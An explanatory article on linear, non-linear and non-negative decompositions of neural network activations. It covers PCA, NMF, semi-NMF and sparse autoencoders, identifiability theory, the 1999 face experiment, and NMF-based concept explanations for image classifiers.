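# Non-linear and non-negative decompositions of neural network activations

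## What it means to decompose a network's activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Decomposing activations means rewriting each list as a combination of simpler components, in the hope that a person can work out what each component represents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, use these decompositions to find out what information a network holds at a given layer and how it uses that information. Most of their methods write each list as a weighted sum of fixed components. Some researchers allow non-linear combinations instead, while others keep the weighted sum but forbid negative weights.

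### Activations and neurons

An activation is the vector x of d numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, a position is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. In an image classifier, it may be a patch of the picture or the whole picture. A layer of 512 neurons produces one number per neuron, so each token becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Running the network over a large body of text gives n such vectors, which form the columns of a matrix X with d rows and n columns. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worked with n = 8 billion activations from one 512-neuron layer of a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

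Many layers apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so their activations are never negative. The residual stream of a transformer, a running total to which each layer adds its output, has both positive and negative entries.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*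 that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features do not prove it, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. The example has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing is in superposition.

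### One equation, four sets of constraints

Decomposition methods look for better directions than the neurons. They approximate each activation as

x ≈ Dz

where D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, and D as a whole is the dictionary. The vector z is the code: its i-th entry says how much of atom i goes into x. A latent is one coordinate of the code together with the pattern it responds to. For the whole data set the equation reads X ≈ DZ.

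The equation alone does not determine the atoms and codes. For any invertible matrix B, the atoms DB and the codes B⁻¹Z have the same product as D and Z, so data that fit one dictionary fit infinitely many others equally well. Constraints are needed to select one. A decomposition is identifiable if the data determine its atoms and codes uniquely, up to order and scale. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* why this matters in practice. If two runs of a method extract different concepts from the same activations, the same instruction to raise or lower a concept changes the network's internal state differently for each run.

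*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) shows that several popular methods minimise the same squared error and differ only in their constraints. The table follows this approach and adds semi-NMF.

| Method | Quantity to minimise | Constraints | How x gives z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | ‖X − DZ‖², after subtracting the mean activation | Atoms orthogonal and of length 1, ordered by variance; codes of either sign | z = Dᵀx |
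| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | ‖X − DZ‖² | X, D and Z all non-negative | Find the z ≥ 0 that minimises ‖x − Dz‖² |
| Semi-NMF | ‖X − DZ‖² | Only Z non-negative | Find the z ≥ 0 that minimises ‖x − Dz‖² |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Average of ‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z) | z non-negative; atoms of length 1; usually m much larger than d | z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) |

PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. A classical theorem shows that no other linear factorisation with the same number of atoms has a smaller squared error. But PCA may miss meaningful features that vary little. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which contributes little to the variation between pictures if it appears in every picture of the class "dog".

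NMF's atoms and weights are all non-negative, so the atoms cannot cancel each other. This is the usual argument for reading them as parts. NMF also needs non-negative data, so it can be used on a layer that ends in a ReLU but not on the residual stream. Most work of this kind on language models therefore uses semi-NMF.

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through a constrained code. Its encoder computes the code, and its decoder reconstructs the input from it. In an SAE, the constraint is that only a few of many latents are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on their 512-neuron layer. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes large codes. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change under small adjustments, so it gives gradient-based training no signal. The atoms need a fixed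 length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the codes small and the atoms long, without reducing the number of active latents. Top-k SAEs, a later variant, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of the code.

### Where non-linearity enters

Each of these methods involves two maps. Coding takes the activation x to the code z, and reconstruction takes z back to an approximation of x. Either map can be linear or non-linear, and calling a method "linear" without saying which map is linear causes much confusion.

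In PCA, the encoder and decoder are both linear. The code is a matrix times the centred activation, so the code of a sum of two centred activations is the sum of their codes.

In NMF, semi-NMF and SAEs, the reconstruction is a linear function of the code, but the code is not a linear function of the activation. For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 0) has the code (1, 0). Reconstructing the activation (0, 1) exactly requires the code (−1, 1), but negative weights aren't allowed, so the best permitted code is (0, ½). The two activations add up to (1, 1), which is the second atom and has the code (0, 1), but their codes add up to (1, ½). No matrix can therefore map every activation to its code. If negative weights were allowed, the two codes would be (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which do add up to (0, 1).

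NMF is thus a linear factorisation with a non-linear encoding step. *ConSim* (2025), a study of how well concept-based explanations help an observer predict a model's outputs, notes that the NMF code comes from solving an equation and not from a matrix multiplication. Fel and colleagues suspect that this non-linear step, which PCA lacks, may be essential for finding good concepts. Their comparison cannot isolate the step's effect, because NMF and PCA also differ in sign and orthogonality.

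The coding step also varies in power. NMF solves a small optimisation problem for every activation, whereas an SAE uses one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives this concern a mathematical basis by distinguishing whether features combine linearly into an activation from whether a linear readout can recover them, and by proving a quantitative gap between linear and non-linear decoding.

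Other models approximate x as g(z), where g is a non-linear function such as a neural network. The word "atom" then loses its plain meaning, because raising one latent can move the reconstruction in different directions depending on the values of the other latents. A model can also keep a linear decoder but reconstruct a non-linear function of x, such as the products of pairs of x's coordinates. Similarly, transcoders, which Barez and colleagues survey, predict the output of a non-linear network block from its input.

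### The linear representation hypothesis

How networks store information determines whether a decomposition needs a non-linear decoder. According to the linear representation hypothesis, activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, one per concept. If this is true, an SAE has the right form, and a non-linear decoder can add little and would make the decomposition harder to interpret.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One good counterexample would be enough to refute the strong version, and the survey lists several, including days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers that lie on a spiral. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a strong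 form of the claim is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but a line is an adequate approximation for many features. Many examples support the weak version, but hardly any result could refute it.

Whether a feature is a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the researcher describes the feature. In their survey, Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, identified black and white discs with only 62–75% accuracy. That looked like evidence of a non-linear code. When the researchers instead used probes to identify which discs belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only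 if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and data set. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to make the hypothesis falsifiable. They assume that x = Dz exactly, that z is non-negative with at most K active entries, and that the atoms are far enough apart that no two such codes give the same activation. They then prove a uniqueness result for inputs that combine the atoms in sufficiently varied ways. No exact dictionary can use fewer than K atoms on every input, and one with fewer atoms in total than D must use at least 2K on some inputs. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should still recover roughly the most common ones if its sparsity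 is well chosen.

SAEs of different sizes should therefore share latents, as should those trained on different texts. Peng and colleagues checked this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 atoms. Between pairs of SAEs trained on five different kinds of text, 26–59% of latents matched. For PCA, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. The theory also predicts that a broad latent that splits into narrower ones as the SAE grows should reappear in a still larger SAE, and Peng and colleagues found examples of this.

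This is good evidence that SAEs do not produce an entirely new set of atoms each time. It is a weaker test of the hypothesis than it seems, because the theory predicts only that "many" latents will match, without a threshold below which it would be wrong. A network with some curved concepts could also produce much agreement. More direct evidence against the strong version would be a concept for which a curve or a surface predicts the network's behaviour clearly better than any single direction, under every reasonable description of the concept.

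### How researchers test a decomposition

Reconstruction error is the easiest check to run. A common form is the unexplained variance, which is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the reconstruction, divided by the average squared distance of x from the mean activation. Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means it is no better than always guessing the mean. A more demanding form replaces x with x̂ in the running network and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Both forms measure how much the decomposition leaves out, but not whether the atoms mean anything, and a method can have the lowest error while doing badly on other measures. On ResNet50, an image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured relative errors of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. The order reversed when they measured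 how much the atoms changed from one subset of the data to another, with 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for K-means.

That second measure is one of the tests of agreement between runs. Researchers repeat the decomposition with a new random seed or new data, pair up the atoms of the two runs, and compute how closely the pairs align. Low agreement is a reason not to rely on an interpretation of any single atom. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an SAE's latents reappear when the seed changes, and the frequent and clear ones reappear most reliably. High agreement rules out an accident of initialisation, but a bias in the method will recur in every run and can be mistaken for a finding about the network.

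To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate it most and describes what it responds to. Careful researchers then check the description on other inputs. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent that seemed to detect Arabic script, which they say they picked because it was easy to check. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share ran from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so a label based on the top examples alone would have made the latent look more specific to Arabic script than it was. Even an accurate label describes only when a latent is active. Because an SAE learns from activations alone, it could pick up a pattern in the text that plays no part in the network's output.

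Only intervention can test whether the network's output depends on a direction. Ablation sets a latent to zero, while steering pushes the activation in some direction or along some path. Both check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum on a prompt of counting numbers, the continuation changed in the way the label predicted. These results show that the output depends on the direction, but not that the direction is the whole concept or the only way to reach it. Barez and colleagues point out that a single direction can make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but that other structures that matter for refusal may remain unidentified. Steering too strongly can also move an activation into a region that the network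 never visits in ordinary use, where its response is weak evidence of how it normally works. Ablating a latent that the network uses may have little effect, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

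## How non-negativity produced parts in the 1999 face experiment

The practice of reading non-negative atoms as parts goes back to an experiment on photographs of faces in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999). The vector x held the pixel brightnesses of one photograph, and no trained network was involved. Lee and Seung compared the components that three methods found in the same photographs. Their argument for NMF concerns only the signs of the numbers, so it applies equally to ReLU activations.

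### Three factorisations of the same faces

Lee and Seung applied NMF, PCA and vector quantisation to 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs of faces. Vector quantisation, which they computed with K-means, represents each face by a single atom. Each photograph had 19 × 19 pixels, so X had 361 rows and 2,429 columns. Each method learned 49 atoms, so D and Z together held about 137,000 numbers, compared with 877,000 in X. With so few numbers, a method can reconstruct the faces well only by finding patterns that many of them share.

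| Method | Constraint | Atoms learned from the faces | Code of one face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector quantisation | One entry of z is 1 and the rest are 0 | Whole faces, each a prototype | One atom |
| PCA | Atoms orthogonal and of length 1; either sign allowed | "Eigenfaces" covering the whole image, some like distorted faces | All the atoms, with positive and negative weights |
| NMF | D and Z non-negative | Small regions, including several versions of mouths and noses | Some of the atoms, with many weights exactly zero |

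Vector quantisation also satisfies NMF's sign constraints, since its atoms are averages of non-negative images and its codes contain only zeros and ones. Yet it finds whole faces, so non-negativity alone can't fully explain the parts. Unlike vector quantisation, NMF can add several atoms together, which makes small atoms useful. Vector quantisation with 49 prototypes can produce only 49 reconstructions, whereas NMF can combine a few mouths, noses and eyes into many faces. The number of atoms also matters, because with 361 of them NMF could reconstruct every face perfectly by using one atom per pixel.

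Lee and Seung also ran NMF on word counts from 30,991 encyclopaedia articles, with 200 atoms. The atoms grouped related words. For example, the article on the United States Constitution combined one atom containing "supreme" and "court" with another containing "president" and "congress". The word "lead" had a high weight in two atoms, one with "metal" and "copper" and one with "person" and "rules".

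Lee and Seung identified the atoms as parts by their appearance and did not score them against any independent list of facial features. They did not claim that non-negativity is sufficient in itself to produce parts, and they expected trouble with objects seen from very different viewpoints or with many moving joints.

### Why forbidding negative numbers removes most alternatives

Without sign constraints, DB and B⁻¹Z fit the data as well as D and Z for any invertible matrix B. This is called rotation ambiguity. PCA's constraints select one of these solutions, but they don't favour solutions whose components are parts of faces.

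A made-up example with three pixels shows the difference. Take the images (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), where the third is the sum of the other two. Lee and Seung computed their PCA atoms by diagonalising XXᵀ, which gives the singular vectors of X. Here those vectors are proportional to (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and the first two images become

(1, 1, 0) = ½ (1, 2, 1) + ½ (1, 0, −1)

(0, 1, 1) = ½ (1, 2, 1) − ½ (1, 0, −1)

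The reconstruction is exact, but the second vector is a contrast that measures how much brighter the first pixel is than the third, and no image contains it as a part. The third pixel of the first image is dark only because a contribution of +½ from one vector cancels −½ from the other.

NMF with two atoms returns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and this is the only exact answer apart from changes of scale and order. If D is the matrix with these atoms as columns, any other exact answer replaces D with DB and multiplies the codes by B⁻¹, for some invertible matrix B. The first row of D is (1, 0), so the first row of DB is the first row of B, which must therefore be non-negative. The third row of D is (0, 1), so the second row of B must be non-negative too. The codes of the first two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their new codes are the columns of B⁻¹, which must also be non-negative. A non-negative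 matrix has a non-negative inverse only if each row and column contains exactly one non-zero entry, so B can only reorder and rescale the atoms.

This proof relies on the zeros in the data. If a pixel is zero in some image, every atom with a positive weight in that image must also be zero at that pixel, because no other atom can subtract its contribution. Under PCA, an atom can be nonzero at that pixel because other atoms can cancel its contribution.

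The way Lee and Seung prepared the photographs may have helped for this reason. They rescaled the brightnesses to a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then clipped them to the range from 0 to 1, so every pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the mean became exactly zero.

### How the multiplicative updates work

To find D and Z, Lee and Seung started from random non-negative matrices and improved them in turn. Their 1999 rules maximise the sum of X log(DZ) − DZ over all pixels and images, which is the likelihood of the data (up to a constant) if each pixel value is a Poisson count with mean DZ. For the squared error, Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave this pair of rules:

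Zₖⱼ ← Zₖⱼ × (DᵀX)ₖⱼ / (DᵀDZ)ₖⱼ

Dᵢₖ ← Dᵢₖ × (XZᵀ)ᵢₖ / (DZZᵀ)ᵢₖ

Each rule multiplies an entry by a ratio of two non-negative numbers, so an entry that starts positive can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a step from each entry, which can make it negative. The multiplicative rule for Z is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, Zₖⱼ / (DᵀDZ)ₖⱼ, which turns the subtraction into a multiplication.

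In the three-pixel example, suppose the atoms are already correct and the image (1, 2, 1) has the provisional code (0.5, 1.5). Then Dᵀx is (3, 3) and DᵀDz is (2.5, 3.5). The rule multiplies the first weight, which is too small, by 3/2.5 to give 0.6, and the second, which is too large, by 3/3.5 to give about 1.29. The squared error drops from 0.5 to about 0.25, and further rounds bring the code to (1, 1).

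Lee and Seung proved that these updates never raise the error, even though steps of this size could in principle do so. They constructed a simpler quadratic function that equals the error at the current code and is nowhere below it. The update moves to the minimum of that function, where the error can be no higher than before.

This guarantee does not ensure that the rules find the best factorisation. The problem is convex in D alone and in Z alone but not in both together, so different starting points can lead to different answers. Gillis (2014) notes in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that finding the best factorisation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every matrix. The rules also keep an entry at zero once it reaches exactly zero, even if raising it would reduce the error. One remedy is to reset such entries to a small positive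 number.

Gillis also explains why NMF tends to produce zeros whichever algorithm is used. At a solution, each entry is either zero or has a value where a small change would not affect the error. If a negative value would have fitted better, the constraint keeps the entry at zero.

### When the factorisation is unique

Now suppose that the only images are (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2). Both are sums of the atoms from before, with codes (2, 1) and (1, 2), but neither shows one atom without the other. For every t between 0 and ½, the atoms

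(1, 1 + t, t) and (t, 1 + t, 1)

reconstruct both images exactly with non-negative codes. At t = 0 they are the two-pixel pieces, and at t = ½ they are the images themselves, up to scale. At t = ⅓ they are proportional to (3, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 3), which are neither. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so it cannot help to choose between them.

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, describe the problem geometrically. The non-negative combinations of the atoms fill a cone with one edge per atom. An exact factorisation corresponds to a cone that contains all the data and lies inside the region where every pixel value is non-negative. Without that outer boundary, as in semi-NMF, one could always widen the cone, so non-negative codes alone never determine the atoms. With the boundary, the cone is unique only if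 the data touch the boundary in enough places. If every pixel value is strictly positive and there are as many atoms as pixels, one can always move the edges. Their argument does not settle every case with fewer atoms, but the two images above fail in the same way.

Donoho and Stodden then prove uniqueness for a family of images built from several parts, each of which can take several positions. They require three things:

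- **Generative model.** Every image is a sum of non-negative atoms with non-negative weights, one atom for each part in each position.
- **Separability.** Each atom has a pixel that is bright in that atom and dark in all the others.
- **Complete factorial sampling.** The data contain every combination of positions.

Under these conditions, any exact NMF with the right number of atoms recovers the true atoms, up to order and scale. To test this, they drew 256 images of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions, and ran Lee and Seung's code on them. It recovered all 16 limb positions, but several atoms also contained faint copies of the torso. The torso violates these conditions because it never changes. Every image shows each limb in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four atoms of any limb, or dividing it among the limbs, still reconstructs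 every image.

The third condition is very demanding. Ten parts with four positions each would need 4¹⁰ images, more than a million. Real faces do not come in every combination of features, so the theorem does not explain why NMF succeeded on 2,429 face images.

Later work on uniqueness has mostly relaxed the sampling condition and added a rule for choosing among exact solutions. In that work, "separability" often means that every atom appears alone in at least one data point. Gillis points out that this makes no sense for faces, since no photograph in the set shows only a nose. The other meaning, that each atom has its own pixel, can give a different answer. For the images (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), it selects the two-pixel pieces, whereas assuming that each atom appears alone in some image selects the images themselves.

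A milder requirement is that the codes be "sufficiently scattered". *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) defines this using a round cone that touches every face of the non-negative region. The codes must spread widely enough that the cone they generate contains this round cone, and a second, technical condition excludes certain rotated solutions. With three atoms, one can draw the codes as points in a triangle whose corners are the pure atoms. The outline around the points must then enclose the triangle's inscribed circle, which is possible without any point at a corner. With two atoms, the round cone fills the whole region, so the codes must include pure examples of both atoms.

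If the codes meet this condition, the true atoms are the unique solution that encloses the smallest volume. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) notes that the result does not need non-negative data or atoms, so it also covers semi-NMF with a volume criterion. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) used a different criterion, which keeps both the codes and the network weights small, to derive the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-NMF. Whether their method recovers the true sources depends on how widely the sources vary and how much their atoms overlap. All these theorems assume that the data are sums of the proposed kind.

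### Faces and bars that did not split into parts

The face result depended on the photographs. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, Hoyer (2004) repeated the experiment on Lee and Seung's faces and again found local parts. On the ORL database, where the faces are less carefully aligned, standard NMF gave atoms that covered the whole face. Hoyer credits this observation to Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), who attributed the difference mainly to alignment in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*. This is plausible because NMF groups pixels that are bright together, and a given pixel shows the same part of every face only if the faces line up. But the two databases contain different photographs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of alignment.

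Hoyer's remedy was to fix how sparse the atoms are. For an atom a with d pixels, he measured

sparseness(a) = (√d − Σ|aᵢ| / √Σaᵢ²) / (√d − 1)

which is 0 when all pixels are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. As he raised this setting from 0.5 to 0.75 on the ORL faces, the atoms changed from whole faces to local features. The reverse also worked. On the original faces, a sparseness of 0.2 for the atoms gave global atoms, and so did a sparseness of 0.8 for the codes with the atoms left free. Hoyer thus made parts appear or disappear by changing a setting, which makes it hard to treat their appearance as a discovery about faces. His results also show that sparse codes and sparse atoms are different requirements, a point that matters for SAEs, whose penalty applies only to the codes.

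Faces have no agreed list of true parts, so Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, used images with known components. Each 8 × 8 image contained a random selection from 16 horizontal and vertical bars, and an algorithm passed if its atoms included all 16. Plain NMF often learned several copies of the same bar, or bars with pixels missing. One cause was occlusion. The pixel where two bars crossed was no brighter than the rest of the bars, so the images were not sums of bars. When Spratling added the brightnesses at the crossings, most of the NMF methods did considerably better.

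Sparseness constraints helped with occlusion, but requiring every atom to have the same sparseness amounts to assuming that all parts are about the same size. With 32 atoms and 100 training images, fixing the sparseness of the atoms raised the average number of bars found to 15.7 out of 16. When Spratling then made two of the bars nine pixels wide and let horizontal bars appear more often than vertical ones, none of the eight NMF methods found all the bars reliably, and only one found them all even once in 25 trials.

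### Additive atoms and meaningful parts

NMF guarantees that its atoms are additive, but its output is at most evidence that they are meaningful parts. An atom is additive if it only contributes positive amounts, which anyone can check from the signs in D and Z. It is a meaningful part if it matches something that exists independently of the factorisation, such as a limb or a bar that the experimenter drew. Every pair of atoms in the family above, from t = 0 to t = ½, is additive, but at most one pair can have produced the images.

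Zeros in the data do not always make the factorisation unique. Gillis gives the example of four three-pixel images, (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Three one-pixel atoms reconstruct them exactly with non-negative weights, and so do three two-pixel atoms. With the one-pixel atoms, every image combines two or three parts. With the two-pixel atoms, each of the first three images is a single part, and the fourth combines all three parts at half strength.

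Spratling similarly judges that some of the face atoms correspond roughly to parts of the face, while others are "arbitrary, but localised, blobs". Readers looking at a gallery of atoms can easily remember the recognisable parts, such as noses, and overlook the rest.

Zeros are also harder to interpret in network activations than in photographs. A zero in a photograph means that no light reached that pixel, so we can reasonably conclude that no bright part was there. But a ReLU layer outputs zero whenever its negative inputs outweigh its positive ones. An NMF of that layer can describe its output as a sum of positive parts even though the network computed it partly by subtraction.

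## Non-negative factorisation of image classifiers and a chess network

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture and apply a ReLU to the results. The ReLU makes their activations non-negative, so NMF can factorise them just as it factorises pixel brightnesses. From 2018, researchers used NMF to see which parts of a picture a classifier treats as similar, and later to explain its decisions. In 2021 a team applied it to a chess program. Sparse autoencoders have since replaced NMF in much of this work, partly because many newer vision networks have both positive and negative activations. The earlier studies still matter because one of them tested on human participants whether NMF's atoms are easier to understand than PCA's.

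### From activations to heat maps

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied NMF to the activations of a trained network and, as far as they knew, were the first to do so. A convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. Each channel holds one filter's response at every position. The deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, one of the classifiers they used, outputs 14 × 14 × 512 numbers for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Each of the 196 positions has a vector of 512 numbers that describes one patch of the photograph.

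For a set of five photographs, the method works like this:

1. Treat every position in every photograph as a separate activation. The five photographs give 5 × 196 = 980 activations, which form the columns of X.
2. Choose a number of atoms m and factorise X ≈ DZ. D has 512 rows and m columns, and Z has m rows and 980 columns.
3. Take one row of Z, which says how much of one atom each patch contains, and fold it back into five 14 × 14 grids. Enlarged to the size of the photographs, the grids become heat maps that show where the atom is active.

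Flattening discards the layout of the photographs, so shuffling the patches would give the same atoms. A heat map can still cover one connected region, such as an elephant's head, because the network gives those patches similar activations. (Neighbouring patches have somewhat similar activations in any case, since the filters for them cover overlapping areas.)

Each atom here is a direction in a 512-dimensional space of channels, so it cannot be viewed as a picture, unlike the atoms in the 1999 face experiment. The part of an image that an atom represents is the region where its weight in the codes is high. The photographs do not need to be aligned, because each patch is a separate data point. In pictures of a gymnast, one atom tracked her legs through several poses.

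With a single atom, the heat map covered most of the gymnast's body. Two atoms separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and four added the beam. Collins and colleagues also labelled the parts in five sets of photographs by hand and measured the overlap, defined as the area shared by a heat map and a labelled region divided by the total area they cover. For a set of elephant pictures, the heat map from one atom overlapped the whole animal by 65%. With four atoms, the overlaps were 58% for the torso, back and head together, 36% for the head, 20% for the torso and 16% for the legs. The overlaps fall short of 100% partly because the 14 × 14 grid is too coarse to follow the outline of a leg.

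The user must choose the number of atoms by hand, and this choice determines which parts appear. The average overlap was highest with three to five atoms, but that result depends on the labels as well as on the network. For pictures of motorbikes, one of three atoms picked out the top of the wheels and another the bottom, a distinction that the labels did not make. With four atoms, one picked out people, who were in 60% of the pictures. Collins and colleagues interpret such sequences of factorisations as a hierarchy of clusters inside the network. NMF does not guarantee a hierarchy, because it computes all its atoms afresh for each number of atoms, whereas PCA keeps its existing atoms and adds another.

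Collins and colleagues argued that cancellation makes PCA's atoms hard to interpret, but they did not run PCA for comparison. Their heat maps also cannot show whether the classification depends on an atom.

### Linking atoms to a classifier's decision

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, connected the atoms to the output and compared NMF with PCA and K-means. They flattened the activations in the same way but ran a separate factorisation for each class, using only pictures of that class. They recommend the last convolutional layer, because in many classifiers only two simple operations follow it. The network averages the activations over all positions to get a vector x̄, and then computes the score of a class as y = wᵀx̄ + b, where w and b are fixed weights. Writing x̄ = Dz̄ + r̄, where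 z̄ is the average code and r̄ is what the factorisation leaves out, gives

y = Σᵢ z̄ᵢ (wᵀdᵢ) + wᵀr̄ + b

where dᵢ is the i-th atom. The importance of atom i is wᵀdᵢ, the amount that one unit of the atom adds to the class score. It is exact and the same for every picture. At an earlier layer the score is no longer a linear function of the activation, and importance becomes an average gradient in the direction of the atom, which is only an approximation.

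The additive reading is limited because NMF's atoms can cancel each other in the class score, even though they cannot in the activation. In the formula, w has entries of both signs, so wᵀdᵢ can be positive for one atom and negative for another.

To measure how faithful the explanations are, Zhang and colleagues replaced each activation with its reconstruction and let the network finish its computation. They tested 5 to 50 atoms per class on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 200 species of birds. PCA kept the predictions closest to the original. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of atoms grew, and K-means did worst. With 30 or more atoms, accuracy was 2–5% lower when the network classified pictures from the NMF or PCA reconstructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the number of atoms by the fidelity needed. That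 is a clearer rule than looking at heat maps, but more atoms give higher fidelity, so the user still has to decide how much fidelity is enough.

They then tested the atoms on 157 people, each of whom saw the results of only one method on one network. In each trial, participants saw a picture with a highlighted region where one atom was strongly active. Next to it were five candidate atoms from the same class, each illustrated by five example pictures, and participants picked the one they thought matched. Participants did this for 15 pictures after five practice ones, and described each candidate in one or two words. The analysis excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

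| Network and pictures | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001 each time), but it beat K-means significantly only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). On a ReLU layer, K-means also has non-negative atoms and codes, so these results fit the idea that signs matter. They give little reason to prefer NMF over simple clustering, except for NMF's better fidelity. PCA also differs from the other two methods in more than signs, and the display may have put it at a disadvantage. Only the regions where an atom's weight was high were highlighted, so participants never saw what the negative end of a PCA atom responds to.

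Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the PCA group reported 78.3% confidence and the NMF group 77.7%, although the PCA group was right half as often. The words participants chose were only slightly more alike for NMF than for PCA on ImageNet, and the difference was significant only for the bird images.

### Finding concepts in crops of pictures

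Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, changed both the data that NMF factorises and the measure of importance. They collected the images that a network assigned to a class, correctly or not, and cut random crops from them. They ran the network on each crop separately and averaged over positions to get one activation vector per crop. They then used NMF to find 25 atoms in all their experiments.

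Because the method includes images the network misclassified, it can explain errors. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential atoms corresponded to dirt and ski trousers, both common in ImageNet's pictures of people with snow shovels or spades.

Fel and colleagues objected that factorising positions, as Zhang and colleagues did, would make grass at the top of a picture a different concept from grass at the bottom. This could happen only if the channels encode where a patch is, because flattening discards positions. A better argument for crops is that people can look at them directly, without interpreting a heat map.

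Atoms from a late layer can mix several concepts, because a classifier's activations for pictures of the same class become more similar in later layers. CRAFT lets the user split such an atom by taking the 10% of crops in which it is most active and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. The initial number of atoms therefore matters less, though the user still has to decide which atoms to split.

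CRAFT measures importance by disturbing the codes and watching the output. It multiplies each entry of a code by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activation, and runs the rest of the network to get a class score y. The importance of atom i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(y)

which is the share of the variance in the score that would remain, on average, if only Mᵢ still varied. As a small example, suppose the score is y = M₁M₂. Its variance is 7/144. For a fixed M₂, the variance is M₂²/12, which averages 4/144, so each atom has an index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the atoms. Unlike wᵀdᵢ, the index works at any layer and captures interactions, but it has no sign. An atom that lowers the score can have the same index as one that raises it.

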